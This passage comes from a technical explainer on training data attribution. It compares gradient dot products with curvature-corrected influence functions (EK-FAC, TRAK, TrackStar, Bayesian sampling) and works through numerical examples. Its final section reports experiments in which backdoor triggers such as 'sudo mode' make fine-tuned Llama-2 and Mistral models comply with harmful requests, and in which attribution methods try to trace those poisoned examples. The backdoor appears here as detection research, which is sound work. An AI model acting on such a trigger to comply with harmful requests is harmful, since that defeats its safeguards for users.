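These results are evidence against using the final checkpoint as a record of the training run. But predicting how the finished model would respond to a further step on z requires only the gradients at that checkpoint.

### Similarity as the network sees it

The dot product also measures how similarly a particular network treats two inputs. *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective* (Charpiat, Girard and colleagues, 2021) defines this similarity by how much the output for one input changes when the parameters are adjusted to change the output for the other. If every adjustment that changes one output changes the other by as much, the network cannot distinguish the two inputs.

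Let f(x) be the output of a network with a single output, and ∇f(x) its gradient with respect to the parameters. The smallest parameter change that raises f(x) by a small amount ε is ε∇f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖². To first order, it changes f(x′) by ε times

∇f(x) · ∇f(x′) / ‖∇f(x)‖².

This measure depends on which example's output is raised. For the linear model f(x) = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, the gradient is the input. Let x = (1, 0) and x′ = (1, 1). Raising the output for x by 0.1 also raises the output for x′ by 0.1, but raising the output for x′ by 0.1 raises the output for x by only 0.05. Dropping the denominator gives a symmetric measure, the kernel k(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′). Dividing the kernel by the lengths of both gradients gives their cosine, which lies between −1 and 1.

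Charpiat and colleagues use gradients of the output, whereas attribution uses gradients of the loss. The chain rule connects them. If r is the slope of the loss with respect to the output, then

g_q · g_z = r_q × r_z × k(q, z).

The score is therefore a similarity multiplied by two prediction errors. If the single-output model gives "Vienna" a probability of 0.9 for both the query and a training sentence, the slope is −0.1 for "Vienna" and 0.9 for "Berlin". A sentence that confirms the query's answer then scores 0.01 × k, and an equally similar sentence with "Berlin" in the same place scores −0.09 × k. The contradicting sentence has nine times the effect because the model already predicts the confirming one well.

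Charpiat and colleagues deliberately leave the loss out of their similarity measure. They argue that similarity should depend only on the network, and that with noisy labels the errors left at the end of training point in random directions. These are good reasons to omit the loss when studying how a network groups its inputs. But attribution has to distinguish helpful documents from harmful ones, and when two inputs are similar (k is positive), the errors alone determine the sign of the score.

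The kernel k is called the neural tangent kernel. Each gradient descent step on z changes the network's output for q by about −η k(q, z) r_z. In *Neural Tangent Kernel*, Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) proved that the kernel governs how outputs change under gradient descent, and that it stays constant during training in the limit of infinitely wide layers, where k would need to be measured only once and only the errors would need tracking. In networks of finite width, the kernel varies during training, so even the similarities at the final checkpoint may differ from those at the step where the model used z.

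### Two similarities inside each layer

Most of a language model's parameters are in linear layers, where the score splits into simpler parts. A linear layer multiplies its input vector a, called the activation, by a matrix W to produce y = Wa. Let δ be the gradient of the loss with respect to y. The gradient with respect to W is then δaᵀ, a table that contains every entry of δ multiplied by every entry of a. A document has many tokens, and its gradient for the layer is the sum of these tables over all of them. The layer's contribution to the dot product is therefore

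Σₛ Σₜ (aₛ · aₜ)(δₛ · δₜ),

where s runs over the tokens of q and t over the tokens of z. The full score adds up the contributions of all layers.

A small example with one token each confirms that the two calculations agree. Suppose the query has activation a = (1, 2) and output gradient δ = (0.5, −0.5), and the training example has a = (2, 1) and δ = (1, 0). The dot product of the activations is 4 and the dot product of the output gradients is 0.5, so the contribution is 4 × 0.5 = 2. Writing out both gradient matrices, multiplying them entry by entry and summing also gives 1 + 1 = 2.

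A pair of tokens contributes strongly only if the two tokens have similar activations at the layer and similar output gradients. The last word of the prompt about Meitner's birthplace and the word before "Vienna" in her encyclopedia entry probably meet both conditions. The word "to" in "the night train to Vienna" also precedes "Vienna", but its activations are probably less similar to those of the prompt's last word. A sentence about Meitner's years in Berlin may have similar activations but opposite output gradients, which would make its contribution negative.

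Since activations represent more than spelling, the score can match texts that share few words. Wang and colleagues tested this with GPT-2, adding up gradient dot products over the training run. They had GPT-4 rewrite training documents, used each new version as a query, and recorded the rank of the original among about 320,000 documents. For heavy paraphrases, the average rank of the original was 32 by dot products and 1.6 by BM25, the word-matching baseline. For new texts that shared only the topic, it was 146 by dot products, 292 by an influence function and 20,917 by BM25. They conclude that training data contributes to outputs that don't resemble it, and that its owners should be compensated. The experiment is weaker evidence of that contribution than of the score's ability to detect a shared topic, because they did not retrain the model without the originals.

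The sum over pairs has drawbacks too. Because the layer applies the same matrix to every token, its gradient doesn't show what each token contributed. Charpiat and colleagues describe the same effect in image networks, where shared weights make the kernel compare spatial averages. A high score may therefore come from one strong match or thousands of weak ones, and positive and negative pairs can cancel.

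### Computing the scores for a large corpus

The simplest method runs a separate backward pass, the computation that produces a gradient, for each training example. For a batch of B examples, Wang and colleagues estimate that this is at least B times slower than ordinary training, because the hardware gains speed by processing many examples together. Storing all B gradients at once also takes B times as much memory as storing one, which *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) describes as prohibitive.

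The factorised form avoids both problems when the query is known in advance. Wang and colleagues add the query to the training batch and run a single backward pass. That pass already produces every a and δ, so they can compute all the dot products without forming any example's gradient. The run takes only slightly longer than ordinary training, while the direct method is more than 30 times slower. The technique assumes plain gradient descent and doesn't carry over directly to Adam, the usual optimizer for language models.

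If queries arrive later, the gradients have to be stored. One gradient of a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per number, so a million documents would need 16 petabytes. Random projection reduces the storage needed by multiplying each gradient by a random matrix P with m rows, where m is far smaller than the number of parameters. If the entries of P are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1/m, then PᵀP equals the identity on average, so the dot product of two projected gradients equals the original dot product on average.

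Any single estimate still has an error. If the entries of P are normally distributed, the error for two unrelated gradients of length 1 has a standard deviation of about 1/√m, or 0.016 for m = 4,096. Among a million unrelated documents, the largest error would be about 0.08, enough to rank an irrelevant document above a weakly relevant one. *Traceprop* (Nautiyal, 2026), which describes a tool for recording gradients during training, gives a worst-case bound for a similar projection. With 100,000 examples and m = 4,096, the error is very likely to stay below about 0.21 for all pairs at once.

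The matrix P can be too large. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million parameters, so projecting its gradient to 1,024 numbers takes a matrix of 17 billion entries. Pruthi and colleagues instead project a and δ separately, each to 32 numbers, and multiply the results to get 32 × 32 = 1,024. The two small matrices have 262,144 entries in total, and the estimate is still correct on average, but Nautiyal notes that the worst-case bound does not cover this version. *GraSS* uses the fact that many entries of a gradient are close to zero. The guarantees for plain dot products also don't extend automatically to influence functions. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* that preserving distances between gradients does not by itself show what happens once one inverts a curvature matrix.

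Another way to save space is to use only some of the parameters. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a model by freezing each large matrix and training two thin ones, whose product is added to it. With a rank of 8, the adapter for the layer above has 65,536 parameters, 256 times fewer than the layer. If the developers fine-tuned the model through the adapter, the adapter's gradients cover every parameter that changed. If someone attaches an adapter to a fully trained model just to compute scores, the scores describe a training step that could change only the adapter.

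Bergson, a library by Quirke and colleagues, supports these options. It can save compressed gradients to disk as an index, which later queries search either exactly or with a faster approximate method. For a model with 200 matrices and 1,024 numbers for each, the index would take up about 0.4 megabytes per document, or 0.4 terabytes for a million documents. Bergson can also stream the corpus and keep only the scores. This needs little storage and no compression, but every new set of queries requires another pass through the data. Sindlinger and colleagues still found that scoring their full corpus with Bergson would take too much compute, so they used a sample of 5 million sentences.

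The dot product's main saving over curvature-corrected scores is in memory. Quirke and colleagues report the largest models for which three libraries completed a full attribution on one machine with eight A100 graphics processors:

| Library | Gradient dot product | EK-FAC |
|---|---|---|
| Bergson | 72 billion parameters | 14 billion |
| Kronfluence | 32 billion | 14 billion |
| dattri | 1.5 billion | 0.77 billion |

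EK-FAC's uncompressed curvature matrices need many times more memory than the model's parameters, and fitting them requires extra passes over the training data. The comparison comes from Bergson's own developers and covers only what fits on the machine, not speed or accuracy. Quirke and colleagues list multi-machine runs on models with more than 70 billion parameters among the features of Bergson 2.4.0, from October 2026.

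Saving gradients while the model trains avoids a separate pass afterwards. Quirke and colleagues report an overhead of about 17% of training time. Nautiyal measured 2.6% for LoRA fine-tuning of a model with 1 billion parameters and 11.3% for one with 6.9 billion. Nautiyal compressed the gradients much more, and these figures include collecting the statistics for a curvature correction. For the smaller model, recording the gradients alone added 0.9%.

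## What is lost when curvature is replaced by the identity

The gradient dot product gives every direction in parameter space the same weight, whereas the influence function gives less weight to directions in which the training loss curves steeply. This difference can change both the size of a score and how the documents rank.

### The score, one direction at a time

Let u₁, u₂, … be the eigenvectors of the Gauss-Newton matrix G, each of length 1, and let λ₁, λ₂, … be their eigenvalues. The component of a gradient g along uᵢ is g · uᵢ. Multiplying by (G + dI)⁻¹ divides this component by λᵢ + d, so

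damped influence of z on q = Σᵢ (g_q · uᵢ)(g_z · uᵢ) / (λᵢ + d).

The dot product is the same sum without the division:

g_q · g_z = Σᵢ (g_q · uᵢ)(g_z · uᵢ).

Leaving out the division matters because gradients tend to be largest in the directions of highest curvature. For cross-entropy, G equals the Fisher matrix, so λᵢ is the average squared component along uᵢ of gradients computed on answers sampled from the model. Gradients on the actual training text probably follow a similar pattern. A typical component along uᵢ then has size √λᵢ, and the product of two such components has size λᵢ. A direction with eigenvalue 100 therefore typically contributes 100 times as much to the dot product as one with eigenvalue 1, whereas the two contribute about equally to the undamped influence function.

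Steep directions often affect predictions on much of the data. For example, moving the parameters in one such direction might make the model predict more commas, which would change the loss on almost every document. The gradients for the query about Meitner's birthplace and the football report could both have large components in that direction, and this match would add to the report's dot product despite being unrelated to Vienna. *Steering by Influence* describes the curvature correction as favouring influence that is specific to a concept over directions that broadly disturb the model.

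When the curvature correction divides by a very small eigenvalue, it magnifies the gradients' components along the corresponding eigenvector, including any noise, and makes the score sensitive to errors in the eigenvalue estimate. Damping adds a constant d to every eigenvalue, which limits the magnification to 1/d.

### A reversed ranking

Suppose a model has two parameters and a diagonal curvature matrix with entries 100 and 1. The query's gradient is (1, 1). Document A has gradient (2, 0) and document B has gradient (0, 1). The dot products are 2 for A and 1 for B, so A ranks first. The undamped influence scores are 2/100 = 0.02 for A and 1/1 = 1 for B, so B ranks first by a factor of 50.

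Each ranking is correct for a different question. One gradient step with a learning rate of 0.01 lowers the query's loss by about 0.02 if taken on A and by about 0.01 if taken on B. But if one document's weight in the training objective rises by 0.01 and the model is then trained to the new minimum, the query's loss falls by only 0.0002 for A, compared with 0.01 for B. The loss on the rest of the data rises steeply when the first parameter moves, so further training would undo most of the step on A.

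Damping moves the influence scores towards the dot product's order:

| Damping d | Score of A, 2/(100 + d) | Score of B, 1/(1 + d) | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0200 | 1.0000 | B |
| 10 | 0.0182 | 0.0909 | B |
| 98 | 0.0101 | 0.0101 | tie |
| 1,000 | 0.0018 | 0.0010 | A |

Above d = 98, A comes first again. The effect of a given d therefore depends on the eigenvalues it is added to. Yu and colleagues used 10⁻¹² for EK-FAC, but even a value that small may not be light damping, depending on the model's curvature.

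The identity approximation ranks documents correctly when curvature is equal in all directions where the query's gradient has a component, since the other directions contribute nothing to either score. It ranks them almost correctly under very heavy damping. In the example, the weights on the two directions differ by a factor of 101/2 = 50.5 at d = 1, by about 10% at d = 1,000 and by about 1% at d = 10,000. The ranking of two particular documents can also be correct under very unequal curvature, for instance when one of them contributes more to the score in every direction.

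### Measuring a parameter in different units

The dot product also depends on how the model is parameterized. If we replace the first parameter θ₁ in the example with φ₁ = 10θ₁, and have the model divide φ₁ by 10 before using it, the model's outputs stay the same. But a change of 1 in φ₁ changes θ₁ by only 0.1, so every gradient's first component shrinks by a factor of 10, and the curvature, a second derivative, shrinks by a factor of 100.

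| | Original units | New units |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature | 100 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Gradient of q | (1, 1) | (0.1, 1) |
| Gradient of A | (2, 0) | (0.2, 0) |
| Gradient of B | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Dot products of A and B | 2 and 1 | 0.02 and 1 |
| Undamped influence of A and B | 0.02 and 1 | 0.02 and 1 |

The dot product's ranking reverses and the influence scores don't change. For any invertible linear change of parameters θ = Mφ, the gradients become Mᵀg and the curvature becomes MᵀHM. The factors of M cancel:

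(Mᵀg_q) · (MᵀHM)⁻¹(Mᵀg_z) = g_q · H⁻¹g_z.

In the new units the curvature is the identity, so the gradient dot product in those units equals the influence function. In general, the undamped influence function is a gradient dot product in coordinates where the curvature is the same in every direction.

Damping breaks this invariance because it adds the same d to every eigenvalue, whatever the units. In the new units both scores are divided by 1 + d, so B stays ahead however large d is, whereas in the original units A overtook B at d = 98. Practical influence scores therefore depend on the parametrisation too, and heavier damping increases that dependence.

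The dot product's dependence on the units of the parameters is appropriate for estimating the effect of a training step. A plain gradient descent step also changes the model's outputs differently when the parameters have different units, and the dot product reflects this if it uses the same parameters as the step. The dependence is a problem when people read the score as a fact about what the model has learned, since two models with identical outputs can give different rankings.

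### Layers, attention heads and adapters

The dot product adds up contributions from all layers, so layers with large gradients have the most effect on the ranking. Their gradients may be large because of the scale of their weights. If one layer's weight matrix W were stored as V, with W = 10V, the layer would compute the same function, but its contribution to every document's score would be 100 times larger.

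Language models contain pairs of matrices whose relative scale is arbitrary. For example, an attention head, the component that lets one token draw information from others, has a query matrix and a key matrix. ("Query" here is unrelated to q.) *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) uses the fact that the head's attention scores depend only on the product of these two matrices. Multiplying the query matrix by c and dividing the key matrix by c leaves every output unchanged, but divides the query matrix's gradient by c and multiplies the key matrix's gradient by c. This rescaling therefore divides the query matrix's contribution to a dot product of two gradients by c² and multiplies the key matrix's contribution by c².

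Suppose document A gets 4 points from the query matrix and 1 from the key matrix, and document B gets 2 and 2.5. A leads by 5 to 4.5. Setting c = 2 divides the query points by 4 and multiplies the key points by 4, so A's score becomes 1 + 4 = 5 and B's becomes 0.5 + 10 = 10.5, which puts B ahead.

Kim tested how such rescaling affects rankings of attention heads by gradient length, but did not compute attribution scores. In 66 tests on text classifiers, rescaling never changed the predicted labels, but a median of only one of the top three heads stayed in the top three. Kim chose the scale factors in these tests deliberately. In the eight public models Kim examined, balancing the paired matrices took factors of only 0.837 to 1.077. By the c² rule, this would change a matrix's contribution to the dot product by at most about 43%, which could reorder documents with similar scores but probably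 not the whole list. Larger factors could arise when developers compress a model, since some compression methods rescale adjacent layers in the same way.

The same problem affects LoRA adapters, whose two thin matrices change the model only through their product BA. If Z_q and Z_z are the gradients of the two losses with respect to the full matrix, the adapter's contribution to the dot product is

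(BᵀZ_q) · (BᵀZ_z) + (Z_qAᵀ) · (Z_zAᵀ).

Multiplying the LoRA factor A by s and dividing B by s leaves their product BA unchanged, but it divides the contribution of A's gradients to the dot product by s² and multiplies the contribution of B's gradients by s². *LoRA Done RITE* (2024) points out that this rescaling can make the factors' gradients arbitrarily large, and that neither gradient descent nor Adam is invariant to the choice of s. Yu and colleagues computed their scores from LoRA gradients, so their dot products depend on the scale the two factors happened to reach during fine-tuning.

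A newly attached adapter usually starts with B = 0 and a random A, so the first term is zero and the whole score comes from the second. Multiplying Z_q and Z_z by the same random matrix is a random projection, so the score is a noisy estimate of the dot product for the full matrix, up to a constant.

Kim suggests rescaling each pair of matrices to equal size before measuring gradients, which made the choice of heads identical in all 66 tests. The rescaling removes the arbitrary scale within a pair, but not the differences in curvature between directions. Kim also warns that an invariant score is not necessarily useful.

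### From the diagonal to EK-FAC

Between the identity and the full curvature matrix there are several approximations that keep part of the curvature. The simplest keeps only the diagonal and divides each parameter's contribution by that parameter's own curvature. Without damping, this makes the score independent of each parameter's units. But it ignores interactions between parameters. Consider the curvature matrix

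[ 1   0.9 ]
[ 0.9   1 ].

If a model with two parameters has a Hessian with 1s on the diagonal and 0.9 elsewhere, the eigenvalues are 1.9 in the direction (1, 1) and 0.1 in the direction (1, −1). The influence function uses the inverse of the Hessian, so it gives the second direction 19 times the weight of the first. The dot product gives both directions the same weight. So does a diagonal correction, because both diagonal entries are 1.

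A block-diagonal approximation keeps the interactions within each layer and drops those between layers, so each of the much smaller blocks can be inverted separately. According to Hong and colleagues, each dropped block measures how similarly changes to two layers affect the model's outputs. They cite a proof that these blocks become negligible relative to the diagonal ones as the number of possible outputs grows. This is encouraging for language models, which have tens of thousands of possible tokens, but the proof covers only randomly initialised networks with at most one hidden layer.

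Even one block is too large to store. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, it has about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries. Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) reduces this by using the structure of the layer's gradient, which for a single token is δaᵀ, the product of output gradient and activation. Each entry of the exact block is an average of products of two entries of a and two entries of δ. K-FAC replaces the average of the product with the product of two averages, which would be correct if the activations and output gradients were independent. It needs only two matrices:

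A = average of aaᵀ, and S = average of δδᵀ.

(This A is unrelated to the adapter matrix.) The inverse is then easy to apply. If V is a gradient written as a matrix, the corrected gradient is S⁻¹VA⁻¹. Without damping, the layer's contribution to the influence score becomes

Σₛ Σₜ (aₛ · A⁻¹aₜ)(δₛ · S⁻¹δₜ),

which is the dot product's sum over pairs of tokens with each of the two similarities corrected separately. Two tokens no longer get a high score just because their activations share a pattern that is common to most tokens.

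The independence assumption can be badly wrong. For a layer with one input and one output, and two equally common tokens, the true curvature is the average of a²δ², while K-FAC multiplies the average of a² by the average of δ². If one token has a = δ = 2 and the other has a = δ = 0, the true curvature is 8. If instead one has a = 2 and δ = 0 and the other has a = 0 and δ = 2, the true curvature is 0. K-FAC gives 4 in both cases, because the averages of a² and δ² are both 2.

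Eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC (EK-FAC) fixes this error by measuring the eigenvalues directly. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* uses the following procedure:

1. Run the model on a sample of text, draw answers from its predictions, and average aaᵀ and δδᵀ for each layer.
2. Find the eigenvectors of the two matrices. Their pairwise combinations are the eigenvectors of the K-FAC block.
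3. Compute sampled gradients again and average the squared component along each combined eigenvector. These averages replace K-FAC's eigenvalues.
4. Express the query's gradient in these eigenvectors, divide each component by its eigenvalue plus d, and convert the result back to the original coordinates.
5. Take the dot product of the result with each training gradient.

In the example with one input and one output, EK-FAC gives the correct values of 8 and 0. For larger layers, it corrects the eigenvalues but keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors, so it can't represent curvature whose eigenvectors differ from K-FAC's.

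| Approximation | Numbers stored for a 4,096 × 4,096 layer | What it keeps | What it discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | none | nothing | all curvature |
| Diagonal | 16.8 million | each parameter's own curvature | all interactions |
| K-FAC | 33.6 million | averages of activations and output gradients | the dependence between them |
| EK-FAC | 50.3 million | K-FAC's directions, with measured eigenvalues | interactions between those directions |
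| Exact block | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | all interactions within the layer | interactions between layers |

EK-FAC uses three times the layer's own storage here, and a larger multiple for layers that are not square. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs, the multiple is about five.

The first four rows also discard interactions between layers. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* also leaves out attention and computes influence using only the parameters of the multilayer perceptrons, the blocks that process each token separately. This allowed scores for models of up to 52 billion parameters, but if a document influenced the model mainly through its attention weights, its score may be too low.

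The eigenvalue correction takes an additional pass over the data. In tests with small networks on images of digits, Hong and colleagues traced most of the approximation error to K-FAC's eigenvalues, but Sindlinger and colleagues saw no clear benefit from correcting them in language models. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes ASTRA, which starts from EK-FAC and iteratively refines the answer to remove EK-FAC's structural errors, using hundreds of further updates per query.

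### Curvature from compressed gradients

TRAK and TrackStar avoid large curvature matrices by first using a random projection to reduce each gradient to a short vector φ. They then estimate curvature from these vectors.

TRAK uses gradients of the log-odds of the correct answer, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is its probability. With this as the model's output, cross-entropy has the same form as the loss in logistic regression, for which the influence function is well understood. If Φ is the matrix whose rows are the training documents' compressed gradients, the score for one model, in Yu and colleagues' notation, is

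φ_q · (ΦᵀΦ + dI)⁻¹ φ_z × (1 − p̄_z).

The matrix ΦᵀΦ has one entry for each pair of compressed coordinates. With 4,000 coordinates, it has 16 million entries for the whole model, which is fewer than the number of parameters in a single 4,096 × 4,096 layer. The last factor uses p̄_z, the average probability of the document's tokens, to approximately convert the log-odds gradient of z back into a cross-entropy gradient. The original method also averages scores over several models trained on random subsets of the data.

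Each coordinate of TRAK's projected gradients mixes parameters from every layer, so TRAK can keep some of the interactions between layers that EK-FAC drops. However, it discards everything outside the few thousand projected directions. It also omits the weight that the Gauss-Newton matrix gives each training example. In logistic regression this weight is p(1 − p), so an example that the model predicts with near certainty contributes almost nothing to the curvature. ΦᵀΦ weights all examples equally, including these.

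TrackStar, the method Chang and colleagues developed for pretraining data, compresses each layer's gradient separately. R is the average of φφᵀ, where φ is a compressed gradient, with entries between different layers set to zero. The method multiplies every φ by R^(−1/2), which gives the gradients equal average size in every direction, and takes the cosine between the results. Without the cosine's division by length, the score would be φ_q · R⁻¹φ_z, an influence score with R as the curvature. R is an empirical Fisher matrix because its gradients are computed on the actual words of the training text.

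TrackStar's R also combines statistics from the training data with statistics from the queries, as Sindlinger and colleagues note. This reduces the weight of directions that all the queries share. If every query has the form "X was born in the city of", matching the template's wording counts for less relative to matching the person's name. Yu and colleagues left out this mixing and an adjustment for the optimizer, so their results apply to a simplified TrackStar.

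Compression makes the curvature matrix small enough to invert directly, but the compressed gradients can still take up a lot of storage. Kreer and colleagues cite up to 87 terabytes for TrackStar's index of C4, a large collection of web text.

### Hessian-free without the identity

Papers sometimes call the gradient dot product "Hessian-free" because it doesn't use second derivatives. Kreer and colleagues also use the term for their Bayesian influence function, which accounts for curvature without computing the Hessian. It samples many models near the trained one and checks whether their losses on z and q rise and fall together.

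Suppose three sampled models have losses of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 on the query about Meitner. Their losses on her encyclopedia entry are 2.8, 3.0 and 3.2, and their losses on a football report are 2.0, 2.1 and 2.0. The covariance with the query loss is 0.02 for the entry's loss and zero for the football report's loss. The entry therefore gets a positive score and the report gets a score of zero.

The justification starts from a probability distribution over parameters w, in which models with a lower training loss are more likely:

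p(w) ∝ exp(−Σᵢ L(zᵢ, w) − (γ/2)‖w − θˢ‖²).

The last term keeps the samples close to the finished model θˢ. Now multiply the loss on z by a weight β. Differentiating the average query loss under this distribution, and remembering that the probabilities must still add up to 1, gives at β = 1

d E[L(q, w)] / dβ = −(E[L(q, w) L(z, w)] − E[L(q, w)] E[L(z, w)]) = −Cov(L(q, w), L(z, w)).

Extra weight on z thus lowers the average query loss at a rate equal to the covariance. Kreer and colleagues keep the minus sign in their score. If we drop it, a positive score again means that z helps.

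Curvature enters through the spread of the samples. Steep directions raise the training loss quickly, so the sampled models vary little along them. If the finished model is at a minimum and the loss nearby is roughly quadratic, the samples have covariance (H + γI)⁻¹, where H is now the Hessian of the summed training loss. To first order, the losses on q and z change by g_q · (w − θˢ) and g_z · (w − θˢ), and the covariance of these two changes is

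g_q · (H + γI)⁻¹ g_z.

This is the damped influence function. In the earlier example, with curvatures of 100 and 1 and no damping, the samples have variances of 0.01 and 1 along the two parameters. The covariances are 2 × 0.01 = 0.02 for document A and 1 for document B, equal to the undamped influence scores. The exact covariance also includes higher-order effects that no formula based on gradients and a single Hessian can capture.

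Kreer and colleagues draw the samples by repeatedly taking a small gradient step on a batch of training data, pulling the parameters back towards the finished model and adding random noise. After each draw they compute the loss on every training and query example being scored. The method needs neither gradients for individual examples nor a separate stage for fitting curvature, but it must pass over all of that data again for each draw. For the largest models in a benchmark with 400 training sequences and 18 queries, it was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC. EK-FAC is the better choice when there are many queries, because it fits the curvature only once.

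In retraining tests with a 2-million-parameter image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the Bayesian method and EK-FAC had similar linear datamodeling scores (LDS). The Bayesian method scored slightly higher on smaller datasets and slightly lower on larger ones, and both methods beat the gradient dot product and a single-model version of TRAK. But the scores varied so much between random seeds that Kreer and colleagues question whether LDS is a reliable measure, or whether influence functions capture the effect of removing data at all.

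On a language model, the Bayesian method did worse than the plain dot product. Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million parameters, on 100 random halves of a set of 4,096 Wikipedia sequences:

| Method | LDS | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.221 | 0.125 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.198 | 0.109 |
| Bayesian influence function | 0.110 | 0.112 |

The value of 0.110 was the best result from a wide search over settings. As written, the paper's LDS formula ranks the queries within each subset instead of ranking the subsets for each query, so these values may not be comparable with those from other papers.

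Kreer and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of sampling from language models and expect better samplers to close it. It may also have contributed that fine-tuning changed all the parameters while the sampler varied only the attention weights, and that the samples stayed very close to the finished model. With the published settings, γ was 50,000 and the training loss had an effective weight of 800, which corresponds to damping of 50,000/800 = 62.5 on the average loss. If the quadratic approximation holds, directions with curvature well below 62.5 all receive nearly the same weight, so the method may have been estimating roughly the gradient dot product plus sampling noise.

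## The argument that curvature hardly matters in large models

With enough damping, the influence function becomes a multiple of the gradient dot product. Some researchers argue that in large models this happens at ordinary damping values too, so the curvature correction takes a lot of computation and changes almost nothing. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution for Large Language Models with Fitting Error Consideration*, for example, drop the Hessian after citing earlier work as evidence that it barely affects the scores. Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, make a fuller case, although they want to estimate how uncertain a model is, not to attribute its outputs to training data. The argument has four premises:

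1. Most eigenvalues of a large network's Hessian are close to zero.
2. The damping constant d therefore decides the inverse in most directions, which makes it nearly a multiple of the identity.
3. In experiments, scores with and without curvature nearly coincide.
4. Curvature estimated from substitute data can distort the results more than leaving curvature out.

### Many flat directions and a few steep ones

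Grünefeld and colleagues cite three studies from 2017 to 2019 for the claim that deep networks have a few large eigenvalues and a vast number near zero. One covers only networks with a single hidden layer. They also cite evidence that fine-tuning a pretrained language model needs to change only a few combinations of its parameters.

On their own, such unequal eigenvalues are a reason not to use the identity matrix. Without damping, a direction with an eigenvalue of 0.0001 gets 100,000 times the weight of one with an eigenvalue of 10. The argument therefore depends on damping to even out the weights.

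The same pattern also implies that gradients lie mostly in the steep directions. The eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix add up to the average squared length of the gradients used to compute it. If 100 eigenvalues equal 10 and a million equal 0.0001, the steep directions contribute 1,000 to the sum and the flat ones contribute 100. This means 91% of the average squared gradient length lies in 0.01% of the directions. An approximation could therefore be accurate in every flat direction and still be wrong for most of the gradient.

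### What damping does to the inverse

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, try to prove that damping takes over. They expand the damped inverse as a series:

(H + dI)⁻¹ = (1/d)(I − H/d + H²/d² − …).

Keeping only the first term gives I/d. Dropping the next term causes an error of about ‖H‖/d², where ‖H‖ is the size of H's largest eigenvalue. Li and colleagues state that the inverse is close to I/d whenever the rank of H (its number of non-zero eigenvalues) is far below the number of parameters.

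But the series converges only if every eigenvalue is smaller than d in absolute value, and low rank doesn't guarantee that. For example, a model with a million parameters could have an H of rank 1, with one eigenvalue of 100 and the rest zero. If d = 0.1, the damped inverse is exactly 1/d = 10 in the flat directions. In the steep direction it is 1/100.1, or about 0.01, so I/d is too large there by a factor of 1,001. The formula gives an error of 100/0.01 = 10,000 in that direction, but the actual error is 9.99.

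One such direction can reverse a ranking. Suppose the query's gradient has a component of 3 in the steep direction and a remainder of length 1 in the flat ones. Document A's gradient has a component of 1 in the steep direction and is otherwise orthogonal to the query's. Document B's gradient is twice the query's remainder. The dot products are 3 for A and 2 for B. The damped influence scores are 3/100.1 = 0.03 for A and 2/0.1 = 20 for B, even though the inverse equals I/d in 999,999 of the million directions.

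Li and colleagues illustrate their result with random matrices of up to 2,048 rows, using d = 0.1. The inverse looks more like the identity as the matrices grow. Grünefeld and colleagues cite this work as empirical verification that damping overwhelms the Hessian in language models. That overstates the evidence, because the matrices were simulated. The evidence from actual language models is indirect and consists of similar attribution results.

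Whether damping dominates also depends on how the researcher sets it. Some implementations set d to a tenth of the average eigenvalue in each layer. If the eigenvalues in the earlier example all belonged to one layer, d would be about 0.00011, and the flat directions would get roughly 48,000 times the weight of the steep ones. Even if damping dominates in every layer, the overall score can differ from the plain dot product, because a separate d for each layer makes the inverse a different multiple of the identity in each one.

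Grünefeld and colleagues do have a reason to treat some damping as more than a numerical repair. If the developers trained the model with weight decay, the objective that the influence function describes includes a term that adds the same curvature in every direction, as damping does. But this justifies only as much damping as the weight decay supplies, which may be less than a researcher adds for stability.

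### Two 7-billion-parameter models on three tasks

Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B with small LoRA adapters. On these models, they compared the gradient dot product with two curvature-corrected scores, LiSSA and DataInf. They also tested representation similarity, which uses no gradients and compares the model's internal activations for the last token of each text.

In the first task, the training set mixed 20 harmful requests and answers with 20, 60 or 230 harmless ones, and the query was a harmful answer from the fine-tuned model. The second used datasets whose classes were emotions expressed in a sentence, ways of transforming a sentence, and types of arithmetic problem. In the third, trigger phrases such as "sudo mode" made the model comply with harmful requests. Accuracy is the percentage of queries whose top-ranked training example was harmful (first task), belonged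 to the query's class (second) or had the same trigger as the query (third).

| Test on Llama-2-7B | Dot product | LiSSA | DataInf | Representation similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 harmful, 20 harmless | 95.0 | 95.0 | 92.5 | 97.5 |
| 20 harmful, 60 harmless | 29.2 | 40.8 | 52.5 | 97.5 |
| 20 harmful, 230 harmless | 0.1 | 0.3 | 7.3 | 97.7 |
| Emotions | 26.7 | 27.2 | 33.2 | 88.5 |
| Sentence transformations | 14.0 | 15.0 | 39.0 | 100 |
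| Arithmetic problems | 98.0 | 98.0 | 99.0 | 100 |
| One trigger | 72.0 | 72.0 | 73.0 | 100 |
| Three triggers | 32.7 | 37.0 | 52.0 | 100 |
| Five triggers | 42.6 | 42.6 | 26.0 | 100 |

LiSSA and the dot product were within one percentage point of each other in seven of these nine tests. On Mistral-7B they were within 0.1 points in all nine. Li and colleagues suggest that damping explains the match, and that earlier successes of influence functions on the arithmetic problems came from matching gradients, not from an accurate inverse.

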